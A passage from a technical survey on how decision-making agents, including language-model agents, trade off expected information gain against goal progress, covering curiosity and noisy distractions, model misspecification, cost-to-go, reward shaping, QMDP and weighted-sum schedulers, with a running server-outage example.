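The yes/no tables list 25 or 100 places, cars or animals. Other tables list 100, 200 or 300 artificial objects, with eight attributes that take up to five values each. Dutta and colleagues tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-5 and GPT-4.1), two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) and xAI's Grok 4, all without tools. The models kept narrowing the set of candidates but needed more questions than the optimal strategy on tables of every size. The paper plots these gaps as curves of remaining entropy but doesn't report how many extra questions the models needed. The prompts printed in the paper list the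 attributes but not the table, which the optimal strategy uses, so some of the gap may come from missing information rather than poor planning.

They also define the greedy rule and warn that it can be suboptimal over several questions, but they don't measure its gap from the optimum. A small example shows how the gap arises. A fault has eight equally likely causes, numbered 1 to 8, and the agent has five yes/no checks:

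| Check | Causes for which the result is yes |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Q | 1, 2, 3 |
| R | 4, 5 |
| S | 1, 6 |
| T | 2, 7 |

The greedy agent starts with P, which splits the causes evenly and gains 1 bit. After that, each check can at best separate one cause from the other three, so the agent needs 3.25 checks on average. Q gains only 0.95 bits, but if the result is no, R splits the remaining five causes into two and three. Starting with Q takes 3.125 checks on average, the fewest possible. The greedy agent does slightly worse because it ignores how useful the other checks will be after the first.

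*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in a stricter game. One copy of a model sees N paragraphs and has exactly log₂ N yes/no questions to find the one that another copy is looking at. With 1,024 paragraphs it has ten questions, so each must gain a full bit. Only two of the models managed this on average. Potash estimated the information per question from the balance of yes and no replies. This estimate correlated with the win rate at 0.88, although six models are a small sample. One model's opening questions got a yes only 22% of the time, which limits the gain to 0.76 bits.

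Wrong replies hurt results as much as poor questions did. Depending on the model, replies matched those of independent judges in 90.0% to 99.4% of rounds. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a perfectly balanced question with a 90% reliable reply gains only 0.53 bits. The questioner gets no signal that a reply was wrong, so it rules out the right paragraph and continues.

### Noise that looks like information

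Some agents don't use a belief and instead look for results they predict badly. This is a common way to make a learning program explore, but it fails when the results are random. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes the standard example, an agent that learns to sit in front of a "noisy TV" because every picture surprises it, even though none helps it predict the next.

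*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reproduces the problem in a grid of 30 × 30 squares. In half of the grid, each visit to a square shows 200 new random bits. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for every bit, so the prediction error can't fall below √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07. In the other half, the agent can learn what each square shows, so its error shrinks with training. An agent that seeks prediction error therefore comes to prefer the random squares as it learns the others. Information gain avoids this because it subtracts the entropy that comes from noise. All 200 bits of entropy in a random square are noise, so the information gain there is zero.

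An agent that seeks surprise can get stuck on random noise, and this is harder to avoid when the agent controls the noise. *CIG* (2026) includes a 3 × 3 button puzzle in which pressing the centre button also gives a robot a random new colour. The agent can keep pressing that button to see new colours without exploring the rest of the puzzle.

However, subtracting noise doesn't remove irrelevant facts. Which replica wrote last is a fixed fact about the service, so looking it up gains 3 bits. A lookup that returned a random replica number each time would gain nothing.

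*Learning progress* is a substitute for information gain that doesn't require an explicit belief. It rewards the agent for the improvement in its predictions after it has learned from an observation:

log p(observation | updated model) − log p(observation | old model).

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a reward of this kind and shows that the reward rises with information gain, but still describes exploration among noisy distractions as an open problem. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* identifies an obstacle for models that learn only from their context, as language models do when reading a conversation. Calculating learning progress requires predicting the same observation again after learning from it, and such a model's own prediction errors don't generally include this second prediction.

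### When the model is wrong

Expected information gain is an average over the predictions of the agent's model, so it is only as accurate as the model. Suppose the log in the outage is right 60% of the time, but the agent believes it is right 80% of the time. The agent expects to gain 0.268 bits from the log, which actually provides 0.028. The agent can't detect the mistake by checking its own entropy, because its entropy still falls by 0.258 bits on average. If it follows the log, its expected utility is 35, not the 65 it predicted. Repairing the configuration immediately would have had an expected utility of 40.

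A slightly wrong model can mislead the agent only to a limited extent. *Stability estimates for the expected utility in Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2022) proves that the error in the estimated gain is bounded in terms of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the true and assumed probabilities of observations. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the assumed one. As *Beyond Expected Information Gain* (2026) points out, it becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to an observation that does occur, and the bound then offers little protection.

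Abdulsamad and colleagues measured the harm from using a wrong model in two problems. The first was an A/B test that divided 100 people between two versions of something to estimate each version's success rate. The model treated the results as coin flips, but they varied more than that. The division with the highest expected information gain led to an error of 0.106, hardly better than the 0.109 from a random division. The second was a regression whose data had more extreme noise than the model assumed. There, choosing by information gain reduced the error from 0.682 to 0.257. A wrong model can therefore cancel almost all of the benefit of choosing probes carefully, or very little of it.

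Their remedy is to trust the data less. The agent raises the probability of each observation to a power α below 1 before applying Bayes' rule, and scores designs by how much they would teach it if the model were wrong in the worst way within a set limit. For α near 1, this score is roughly

EIG − ((1 − α)/2) × (variance of the information gained),

so the agent avoids designs whose gain is unreliable. With α = 0.115, the error in the A/B test fell to 0.090 for a random division and 0.071 for the best one. About half of the improvement therefore came from more cautious conclusions, and half from a better choice of design. The agent has to choose α before it knows how wrong its model is.

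Caution can also slow learning when the model is right. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) used sometimes-corrupted measurements to look for two signal sources. In their illustration, standard information gain failed to locate both sources, while a method that gave suspect measurements less weight found them. In a drug-concentration problem with a correct model, however, the cautious method learned more slowly than the standard one.

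Part of the trouble is that the agent uses the model twice, to choose the data and then to interpret them. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, separate the resulting errors. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best approximation that the model allows, and f̂ what the agent has learned. Then, averaged over the cases where the agent will use its predictions,

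(f̂ − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄).

No data can reduce (f̄ − f*)², the error built into the model. More data can reduce (f̂ − f̄)², but the last term may add to the total or offset part of it, depending on where the data come from. Tang and colleagues fitted a straight line to data from a curve. The ends of the range are the most informative places to measure a line's slope, but a line fitted only to data from the ends can be badly wrong in the middle. In this and two other problems, the best results came from a score that also favoured typical inputs and errors likely to offset each other.

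A greedy agent may avoid the one probe that would expose an error in its model. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an example in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two experiments to learn an unknown number θ. According to the agent's model, the first experiment returns θ plus noise, and the second returns only noise around zero. The second actually returns noise around some other number. Because the model gives the second experiment an expected information gain of zero, the agent repeats the first forever.

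Ma and colleagues then tested several methods on 400 simulated systems whose true mechanism could be missing from the agent's initial set of models. Each method could run up to 32 experiments. Choosing experiments for which the candidate models made different predictions found the exact mechanism in 57.75% of cases, compared with 47% for experiments spread evenly over the possible range. The best method found it in 89.5%. It paired each proposed change to the models with an experiment to test whether the change was needed, and adopted a change only after the data had ruled out the current models. In 200 further systems, no available change could produce the true mechanism. The best method detected this in 88% of cases and accepted a wrong model in 5.5%.

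## Expected goal progress

The other half of a one-step score is the progress that a step should make toward the goal. To measure it exactly, an agent needs the *cost-to-go* J(s), the expected cost it still has to pay from state s before it reaches the goal, assuming it acts optimally from there. The cost may be time, money or the damage from mistakes. If a step leads from state s to state s′, its expected progress is the expected fall in cost-to-go:

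progress = J(s) − E[J(s′)].

*LEAP* (Gökbakan, Caron and Souères, 2026) used a measure like this to train a simulated four-legged robot to cross ground with pits and narrow bridges. On flat ground far from any hazard, the cost-to-go equals the straight-line distance to the goal. Slopes and nearby edges increase the cost-to-go per metre, and places where the robot can't stand have an infinite cost-to-go. A spot behind an obstacle can therefore have a high cost-to-go even if it is close to the goal on a map.

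### When looking one step ahead is enough

For an agent that can see the state, the Bellman equation in terms of costs is

J(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + E[J(s′)]],

where c(s, a) is the cost of step a itself. It follows that for every step

J(s) − E[J(s′)] − c(s, a) ≤ 0,

with equality for the optimal steps. The left side is the step's *net progress*, its progress minus its own cost. An agent that always takes the step with the highest net progress therefore acts optimally, although it looks only one step ahead, because J already accounts for everything that comes later. If all steps cost the same, plain progress ranks them in the same order. (Free steps are an exception, since the agent could repeat them forever without any loss.)

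Such an agent fails only if its estimate of J is wrong. For example, a maze has six rooms in two rows of three, and each move costs 1. The agent starts in the upper middle room and the goal is the upper right room, but a wall separates them. The only route goes left, down, along the bottom row and up to the goal.

| Room, in order along the route | Grid distance to the goal | True cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|
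| Upper middle (start) | 1 | 5 |
| Upper left | 2 | 4 |
| Lower left | 3 | 3 |
| Lower middle | 2 | 2 |
| Lower right | 1 | 1 |
| Upper right (goal) | 0 | 0 |

The true cost-to-go gives a progress of 1 for every move along the route. Grid distance counts rows and columns but ignores walls, so it gives a progress of −1 for each of the first two moves. A greedy agent that uses grid distance and is allowed to stand still never leaves the first room. If it has to move, it goes left, then goes back because that looks better than going down, and alternates between the two rooms forever. It would have to look five moves ahead to see the grid distance fall below its starting value.

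Small errors can also cause large losses. *Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Hauskrecht, 2000) gives a limit on the loss for an agent that solves the Bellman equation by repeated updates and stops early. If the last update changed no value by more than ε, acting greedily on the result loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this limit is 198 times ε, though the actual loss may be much smaller.

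### Substitutes for the exact cost-to-go

Calculating J for every state amounts to solving the whole problem, so most agents estimate it. The simplest estimate is a hand-designed measure of distance to the goal. In *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*, Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis (2026) measured the progress of a drone with a movable camera mainly by how much its straight-line distance to the target decreased.

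Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) tried two other hand-made estimates in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Klassen (2016) explains them in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In one grid, a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Ng and colleagues divided the grid distance by 0.8, since a move toward the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress. In another grid, the agent had to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal, which makes five subgoals. With n subgoals done, they estimated that (5 − n − 0.5)/5 of the work remained, where the 0.5 puts the agent halfway to the next subgoal. Counting subgoals is easy, but this estimate treats them all as equally long and doesn't change between one flag and the next.

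An agent can also measure progress by its estimated chance of success. If only success matters, not the number of steps, the cost-to-go is the chance of failure under the best policy.

Language-model agents often work on tasks with no obvious measure of distance to the goal, such as repairing a server. Developers can instead train a *process reward model*, which scores individual steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an outcome reward model, which judges only the final answer. *AgentPRM* (2025) trains a model to predict how likely an agent is to succeed after taking a given step in a given state. The paper calls this probability the step's promise, and also scores how successive steps depend on each other.

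*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores an agent's steps without training a separate reward model. It calculates each score from two versions of the agent's language model, one trained by reinforcement learning and one used as a reference. The score estimates the step's *advantage*, the value of taking the step minus the value of the situation before it. When values are negative costs-to-go, the advantage equals net progress. Using these scores to choose among several complete attempts at a task raised success rates more than several alternatives did, including process reward models trained for that task.

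Robots have similar models. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) describes a model that uses the robot's observations to predict how many steps remain until success. In one sequence, the robot let go of a peg too early, and the prediction spread out to cover both quick and slow recoveries, then narrowed as the robot recovered. According to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), developers also take models that accept text with images or video and fine-tune them to give progress scores on request. One of these, ProgressLM, writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. Some of the models listed in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) predict the steps remaining, while others predict the progress between two images, the progress within a subgoal, or the value of an action, so their scores are not interchangeable.

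Many learned estimates also depend on the policy that produced their training data. The steps-to-go model predicts how long that policy would take, which may be much longer than an optimal policy would need. A good step can then score poorly because the demonstrators usually handled the next part badly.

### Progress as a training bonus

A program that learns by trial and error may take a very long time to find a goal if it earns a reward only on arrival. Designers therefore often add a bonus for progress, which is called *reward shaping*, but this can teach the program the wrong behaviour. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In a simplified version, each move loses 1 point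 and each move toward the goal earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back gains 1 point overall, so the agent can keep gaining points forever without reaching the goal.

Ng and colleagues solved the problem by giving each state a *potential* Φ(s), a rough measure of how good the state is, and setting the bonus to

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, a move back now loses the 3 that a move forward gained, so the round trip has a total reward of −2, the same as without any bonus. If Φ is the negative of the estimated cost-to-go and there is no discounting, F equals the estimated progress.

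Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policy is best. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward for taking step a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Adding F to every reward changes this to

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The potentials of all later states cancel out, since the agent gains each one on arrival and loses it on departure. Only Φ(s) remains, and it is the same for every step available in s, so the steps keep their order even if the potential is badly wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it uses potentials from an AI model and improves them during training. It also notes that in episodes of finite length, the potential must be zero in every final state.

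The maze shows the difference between adding progress to the reward and acting greedily on it. Let the potential be minus the grid distance. Including the reward of −1 per move, the five moves to the goal bring −2, −2, 0, 0 and 0, a total of −4. Going back and forth between the first two rooms brings −2, 0, −2, 0 and so on, so the total falls without limit. A learner that maximises the total therefore still chooses the route to the goal. A greedy agent compares only the next bonus, so it never gets past the first two moves to the later ones, where positive bonuses make up for the earlier negative ones.

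Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potential as its initial estimate of the values. For the learner, the potential is thus a first guess that experience can correct, whereas a greedy agent treats it as final. If the guess is exact, the best step in every state has an average shaped reward of zero and every worse step has a negative average, so the greedy agent and the learner prefer the same steps.

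### QMDP: assuming the uncertainty will vanish

So far the agent could see the state. If it can't, the simplest remedy is to solve the problem as if it could, then average over the belief. This is the *QMDP* approximation of Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The agent takes the step with the highest

Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a),

where Q comes from the problem with visible states. As *Offline Belief State Planning* (2022), a textbook chapter, explains, this amounts to assuming that the agent will see everything after its next step. QMDP therefore never underestimates what the agent can achieve, and usually overestimates it.

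Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, one step away from two doors. One door gives 100 points and the other takes away 50, and the prize is equally likely to be behind either. A sign one step behind the robot shows which door has the prize. The robot loses 1 point for every step, and opening a door counts as a step. The best plan is to walk to the sign, return to the doors and open the right one, which takes four steps and earns 96 points.

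QMDP scores the step toward the doors at 98 and the step toward the sign at 96, because it assumes the robot will know the right door when it gets there. So the robot walks to the doors without knowing which one to open. Opening either door now scores 24 and stepping back scores 97, so the robot steps back. Then it walks to the doors again, and it never reads the sign.

QMDP can choose a probe, as Hauskrecht points out, although some descriptions conclude that it never does. *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations*, by Platt, Tedrake and colleagues, says more carefully that an agent using QMDP never acts for the explicit purpose of reducing uncertainty. In the outage, repairing the configuration scores 40 and repairing the database 10, but reading the log scores 100 − 5 = 95, because QMDP assumes that the agent will know the cause afterwards. The log would score 95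 even if its readings were random, and looking up the last replica to write scores 100. QMDP may therefore choose a probe as a way of waiting, but it never scores a probe higher for being more informative.

The approximation can still work well where the best policy doesn't need to give up reward to gather information. Hauskrecht also tested using the QMDP values in a one-step lookahead that took the possible observations into account. In a maze of 20 rooms, where the robot could check for walls and its moves often took it to the wrong place, this gave better results than using the values directly, but each decision took longer.

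### Progress over states or over beliefs

QMDP is the same as choosing the highest net progress when the cost-to-go belongs to world states and the agent averages it over its belief:

J̄(b) = Σₛ b(s) J(s).

A pure probe changes neither the state nor, on average, the belief. It therefore leaves the expected value of J̄ unchanged and makes no expected progress, however much it would reveal. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses an average of this kind as a potential. Its agents have unreliable sensors, so they hold a belief about which stage of a task they have reached. Apart from discounting, an observation that only tells such an agent its stage has an expected bonus of zero. A one-step rule that measures progress this way needs a separate term for the value of information.

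The alternative is to define the cost-to-go over beliefs, as the expected remaining cost if the agent acts optimally on what it knows and will learn. Platt and colleagues use this kind of cost-to-go to plan for a simulated robot that has to locate an object while grasping it.

In the outage, losses are measured against a baseline of zero for the right repair. Reading the log loses 5, and a wrong repair loses 150. The cost-to-go over states is zero because an agent that knew the cause would lose nothing. The cost-to-go over beliefs starts at 35, with 5 for reading the log and 30 for a 20% chance of losing 150.

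| Step | Expected cost | Progress over states | Net | Progress over beliefs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | 5 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Look up the last replica to write | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the configuration | 60 | 0 | −60 | 35 | −25 |
| Repair the database | 90 | 0 | −90 | 35 | −55 |

Measured over beliefs, reading the log yields a progress of 5, which equals its cost. It beats repairing the configuration immediately by 25, the net value of information calculated earlier. The lookup ties with reading the log only because the lookup has no cost here and the agent can do it just once.

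A separate term for information would count the benefit of the log twice, which can change the decision. Suppose the agent starts 80% sure that the configuration is bad, so an immediate repair is best. Measured over beliefs, the repair has a net progress of 0 and reading the log has a net progress of −5, although reading it would still provide 0.18 bits of information. If the score adds more than about 27 units of utility per bit, the agent reads the log instead of making the repair and loses 5 units on average.

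An information bonus avoids this harm if it is a difference of potentials and the agent maximises its total reward over the whole task. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) shows that potentials defined over beliefs leave the best policy of a POMDP unchanged. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) uses the same principle for exploration bonuses. Suppose the outage agent earns a bonus for each bit of uncertainty about the cause that it removes, and for each bit that remains when it makes the repair. Every policy then earns the bonus for 0.971 bits in total, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This guarantee does not extend to a one-step rule, because it counts only the bonus from the next step.

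Gökbakan and colleagues show that a robot can learn to look around without an information bonus. Their progress measure is defined over world states, so moving the camera earns nothing directly, and a detour that returns to its starting point makes no net progress. But training maximised the reward over whole episodes, and the robot learned to look where doing so helped it reach the goal. On unfamiliar terrain it succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a camera that swept back and forth on a fixed schedule and 34.5% for a stationary camera. When another version received the full map, its camera drifted into a corner and stayed there.

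Malczyk and colleagues added an information bonus for every small block of space that the drone saw for the first time. The bonus is not subtracted at the end of an episode, so it rewards the drone for seeing more than the flight requires. With 30 obstacles, the bonus raised the share of the space the drone saw from 43.4% to 63.4%. The drone reached its target in 94.3% of flights with the bonus and 95.4% without it.

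## Adding information gain and progress with a fixed weight

An agent that has estimates of information gain and goal progress can apply the weighted-sum rule. AOI, the cloud-repair system from Bai and colleagues, uses a version that also subtracts risk and cost.

### How AOI chooses a step

AOI's coordinating agent, the Observer, breaks a complex incident into subtasks, marks each one as a probe or a repair, and prioritizes them based on their dependencies. The read-only agent, the Probe, writes a script for each probing subtask and checks that the script changes nothing before running it. The Executor makes the repairs. After saving its checkpoint, it draws up a plan and asks the Probe for fresh readings before any action that needs them.

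The Observer ranks candidate steps with the score

Score(a, t) = λ I(a, t) + (1 − λ) G(a, t) − μ R(a, t) − ν C(a, t).

Here I is the expected information gain of step a at time t, G is its estimated progress toward the desired state, R is its operational risk and C is the resources it uses. The exploration weight λ is 0.35, so one unit of information counts as much as 0.35/0.65 ≈ 0.54 units of progress. Bai and colleagues chose μ and ν on validation scenarios and then kept them fixed. The Observer considers only repairs whose prerequisites are complete and whose risk is below a safety threshold, however high their scores.

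In one simulated incident, two parts of a service had conflicting network settings. The Probe confirmed the conflict, and the Executor then restored an earlier configuration. Total downtime was less than three minutes.

### What the experiments measured

Bai and colleagues tested AOI, with GPT-4 as its language model, on 1,000 simulated incidents covering 50 types of fault. They then removed its main parts one at a time:

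| Version | Incidents resolved | Average repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.2% | 22.1 minutes |
| Without dynamic scheduling | 90.1% | 26.7 minutes |
| Without layered memory | 89.4% | 27.5 minutes |
| Without compression of logs and results | 88.5% | 29.8 minutes |
| One agent instead of three | 84.6% | 31.4 minutes |

Removing the scheduler increases repair time by several times the variation between runs, so the effect is probably real. Bai and colleagues describe this as the largest increase from removing any single module, but their figures show larger increases for memory and compression.

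The comparison also removes the whole scheduler, which orders tasks by their dependencies, holds back risky repairs, and weighs information against progress. The weighted sum may therefore account for most of the difference or very little of it. A more direct test varied λ between 0.2 and 0.8, and performance peaked at 0.35. Bai and colleagues give no results for the other values, so it isn't clear how much a poorly chosen weight would reduce performance. They also don't explain how AOI estimates I and G, or in what units, which makes the value 0.35 hard to use in other systems.

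Their paper proves that the scheduler converges, but only by assuming much of what the proof needs, including that total regret over T rounds grows no faster than roughly √T. Rules that give a bonus to options the agent has seldom tried can have this property, but the score above contains no such bonus. The theorem then limits how much longer AOI takes than the best static schedule, which is a weak standard for a system meant to react to what it finds. In the outage, the best single action without looking at anything first is to repair the configuration, which is worth 40, while the optimal policy is worth 65.

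The limit also contains a term proportional to λ that doesn't shrink with more rounds. The limit is therefore tightest when λ is as small as possible, so it gives no reason to prefer 0.35.

### The rule applied to the outage

To apply the rule to the outage, let a repair's progress be its chance of success, measure information in bits, and ignore risk and cost for the moment. With λ = 0.35, the scores are:

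| Step | Information gain | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the configuration | 0 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| Repair the database | 0 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| Read the log | 0.268 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Look up the last replica to write | 3 | 0 | 1.05 |

The agent therefore looks up the replica. Reading the log, the correct first step, has the lowest score of all.

Changing λ doesn't help. Neither probe makes any progress, so the log scores 0.268λ and the lookup scores 3λ, about eleven times as much whatever the weight. The agent repairs the configuration immediately when λ is below 1/6 and looks up the replica when λ is above it. Bai and colleagues tried only values above 1/6.

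Repeating the lookup would gain nothing, so the agent now chooses between the log and the repairs. At λ = 0.35 it repairs the configuration, for an expected utility of 40, the same as if it had never probed. If λ were above about 0.69, it would read the log next. But a real service has thousands of irrelevant facts that offer more bits than the log, and the agent would look up all of them first.

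Adding the cost and risk terms, left out so far, still doesn't rank reading the log above the lookup. The cost term penalizes reading the log but not the lookup, so it widens the gap between them. The risk term lowers the scores of the repairs, which makes the agent probe more but doesn't affect which probe it chooses.

AOI's safety threshold could improve the agent's choices. Suppose the risk of a repair is its chance of being wrong, and the threshold is 0.3. Both repairs are too risky at first, so the agent looks up the replica and then, with no other probe left, reads the log. The repair that the log indicates now has a risk of 0.14 or 0.27, depending on the reading, and the agent makes it. Apart from the unnecessary lookup, this is the optimal policy. The agent behaves this way for any λ above zero, so it reads the log because of the threshold, not the weight.

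Even if the agent counts only information about the cause, at λ = 0.35 it repairs the configuration without reading the log, since 0.39 still beats 0.09. The score gives the repair credit for its full 0.6 chance of success, as if reading the log first meant giving that up. In fact the agent can still make a repair afterwards, with a chance of success that the log has raised to 0.8. (Measuring progress over beliefs would give the log credit for this, but the information term would then count the same benefit twice.)

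### Bits, nats and other scales

The agent's choice can also depend on the unit of information. Suppose it is choosing between a probe that gains 1.5 bits and the repair that scores 0.39. In bits, the probe scores 0.35 × 1.5 = 0.525, so the agent probes. One bit is about 0.693 nats, so in nats the same probe gains 1.04 and scores 0.364, and the agent makes the repair.

Changing the unit has the same effect as changing the weight. A weight of 0.35 on a gain in nats leads to the same choices as a weight of 0.27 on a gain in bits. The unit for progress matters too. If one program records a 60% chance of success as 0.6 and another as 60, the repair scores 0.39 in the first and 39 in the second, so the second program will hardly ever probe.

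Rescaling the entropy to lie between 0 and 1 removes the difference between bits and nats. Melo and Ribeiro (2005), in *The Use of Transition Entropy in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, do this by dividing the entropy by its largest possible value, the logarithm of the number of states. The outage has 16 states, so the largest possible entropy is 4 bits. The log's gain becomes 0.067 and the lookup's 0.75. At λ = 0.35 the lookup scores 0.26, and the agent repairs the configuration instead.

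But the result now depends on how many states the model includes. If an engineer adds an irrelevant fact with 16 possible values, the largest possible entropy doubles to 8 bits and the log's score falls by half, although the log is as useful as before. A weight tuned for a small model may therefore be wrong for a more detailed model of the same service.

### Probing until the belief is certain enough

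Some rules do not add information gain and progress together. In the 1990s, robot designers needed a way for robots to navigate without solving a POMDP. *Acting Uncertainty* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien, 1996) compared several heuristic strategies in simulation and on a real robot. In *dual-mode control*, a heuristic of this kind, the robot takes the step that is expected to reduce entropy most while the entropy of its belief is above a threshold. Below the threshold, it pursues its goal as if it knew where it was.

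The threshold needs no exchange rate between information and progress, but someone still has to choose its value. In the outage, the agent should read the log if it is less than 76.7% sure of the cause, which corresponds to an entropy above 0.78 bits. A threshold of 0.78 bits therefore gives the correct first step, provided that the agent counts only uncertainty about the cause. But if the log then points to the database, 0.845 bits of uncertainty remain, so the agent should keep probing under this rule even though it has no useful probe left. An agent with a threshold needs another instruction for when its useful probes run out, or it may never act.

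Melo and Ribeiro identify a deeper problem with dual-mode rules, which assume that an agent is worst off where its entropy is highest. That isn't always true. Suppose that repairing the database when the configuration is at fault is worth 40 instead of −50, because it still does some good, and the other payoffs stay the same. An agent that thinks the two causes equally likely has the highest possible entropy, 1 bit, but repairing the database is a fairly safe choice worth 70, and reading the log first would add only 4 net. If the agent is instead 71.4% sure that the configuration is bad, its entropy falls to 0.86 bits, but both repairs are worth only 57, and reading the log first adds about 21. With a threshold of 0.9 bits, the agent would probe in the first situation and not in the second, where the probe is worth five times as much.

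Entropy also doesn't depend on where the possible positions are. In a 2012 textbook chapter on POMDPs, Spaan discusses robots that summarise their belief by an average position and an entropy, and warns that this is likely to fail when the belief has more than one peak. For example, the entropy is 1 bit whether a robot is equally likely to be in either of two neighbouring squares or in either of two similar corridors at opposite ends of a building. The same move probably suits both squares, but the right move for one corridor may be wrong for the other. The average of the two corridor positions is also somewhere in the middle of the building, where the robot isn't.

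### Switching between curiosity and reward

Another approach keeps two complete policies, one for learning and one for earning rewards, and lets the more promising one choose each step. Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, propose this as a model of how animals explore. In the simple version that they tested, the agent follows the reward policy if

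last reward ≥ last information gain − η,

and otherwise follows the curiosity policy. The number η is a *boredom threshold*, which stops the agent from exploring for the sake of tiny amounts of information. Peterson and Verstynen say that they can't yet derive the best value for it.

Peterson and Verstynen compared this rule with other ways of exploring in several bandit tasks with between 4 and 121 options. It usually matched the alternatives or did slightly better. The difference was clearest in a deceptive task, where the reward from the best option dipped during the first 20 trials before recovering. Strategies that explored for the sake of reward did little better than chance in this task, while the curious agent kept exploring. When every agent was given 1,000 random settings, the curious agent also collected markedly more reward overall, so it depended less on careful tuning.

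This rule suits bandit tasks, however. Nearly everything the agent can learn in them concerns the payoff of some option, so they contain nothing like the replica lookup. In the outage, the agent would compare a gain of 3 bits with a 0.6 chance of success and look up the replica. When every step is either a pure probe or a pure task action, this direct comparison gives the same choices as a weighted sum with λ = 0.5.

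The rule also depends on the units of reward. Most of the bandit tasks gave rewards of 0 or 1. If a success gave 100 instead, the best strategy for collecting rewards would be the same, but the agent would hardly ever be curious after a success. Peterson and Verstynen assume that information and reward are equally important, and their proof of optimality is for an objective that sums the larger of the two at each step. They acknowledge replacing the original problem, maximising reward alone, with a related one that is easier to solve.

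### Weights that change during a task

With a fixed λ, information gain has the same weight at every step of a task, although information is usually more useful early on. The agent can reduce λ as it becomes more certain or as it runs out of steps.

Melo and Ribeiro's method does the former. Before the task begins, it solves two problems in which the agent can see the state. One is the original problem, and the other has altered rewards that favour informative steps. During the task, the agent scores each step by

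Σₛ b(s) [h Q_info(s, a) + (1 − h) Q(s, a)],

where Q and Q_info are the step's values in the original and altered problems, and h is the current entropy on the scale from 0 to 1. An agent that knows the state has h = 0 and simply pursues the goal. In tests on standard small problems, including the tiger, the method did at least as well as QMDP where QMDP was already close to optimal. It was also close to optimal in cases where QMDP clearly failed.

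Uncertainty about irrelevant facts can distort this weight too. In the outage, h starts at 0.99. If the agent reads the log and finds evidence that the configuration is at fault, it becomes 86% sure of the cause, but h falls only to 0.90 because the agent still doesn't know which replica wrote last. The agent will then keep favouring information when it should make the repair.

The other option is to reduce the weight as the budget runs out, because an answer is useful only if the agent has steps left in which to use it. A simple schedule for three steps might set λ to 0.9, then 0.6, then 0.3. If the log is the only probe, it scores 0.24 on the first step and the repair scores 0.06, so the agent reads the log and makes the indicated repair on the second step. If the replica lookup is also available, the agent spends the first step on that. By the second step, λ has fallen to 0.6, so the log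 scores 0.16 and the repair 0.24, and the agent never reads the log.

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, found a similar difficulty with fixed weights when they trained language-model agents to work with a user. An agent had up to 15 turns, in which it could gather information from its environment or make a request that needed the user's feedback, such as checking an answer. The obvious training reward is

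task reward − w × (number of requests to the user).

Yao and colleagues tried three values of w. A higher penalty could reduce the burden on the user, but it could also make the agent worse at the task by discouraging it from exploring. No value improved the trade-off between user burden and task performance.

They then set w to zero and trained the agents on examples of better behaviour, which included gathering information early and shifting toward an answer as turns ran out. Further training penalised agents for making requests to the user two turns in a row. The resulting agents did better at their tasks than agents from standard reinforcement learning, and asked less of the user. This supports adjusting to the budget only indirectly, because Yao and colleagues taught several habits at once, including tracking and revising hypotheses, and their weight was part of a training reward for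 whole conversations, not a score for single steps.

### When a fixed weight is good enough

Despite these problems, a weighted sum has practical advantages. It requires little computation, since an agent with twenty possible steps needs only twenty estimates of information and twenty of progress. It is also easy to adjust, because an engineering team can replay past incidents with different values of λ and keep the value that resolves the most incidents. Nobody has to specify in advance how damaging a wrong repair would be, which is often hard to quantify.

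A fixed weight can work very well in a narrow setting. Suppose the outage agent counts only information about the cause, and its designers tune λ over many similar outages in which the initial evidence varies. With λ at about 0.79, the agent reads the log when it is less than 76.6% sure of the cause and otherwise makes a repair. The optimal threshold is 76.7%, so the agent makes almost the same choices as it would with full planning.

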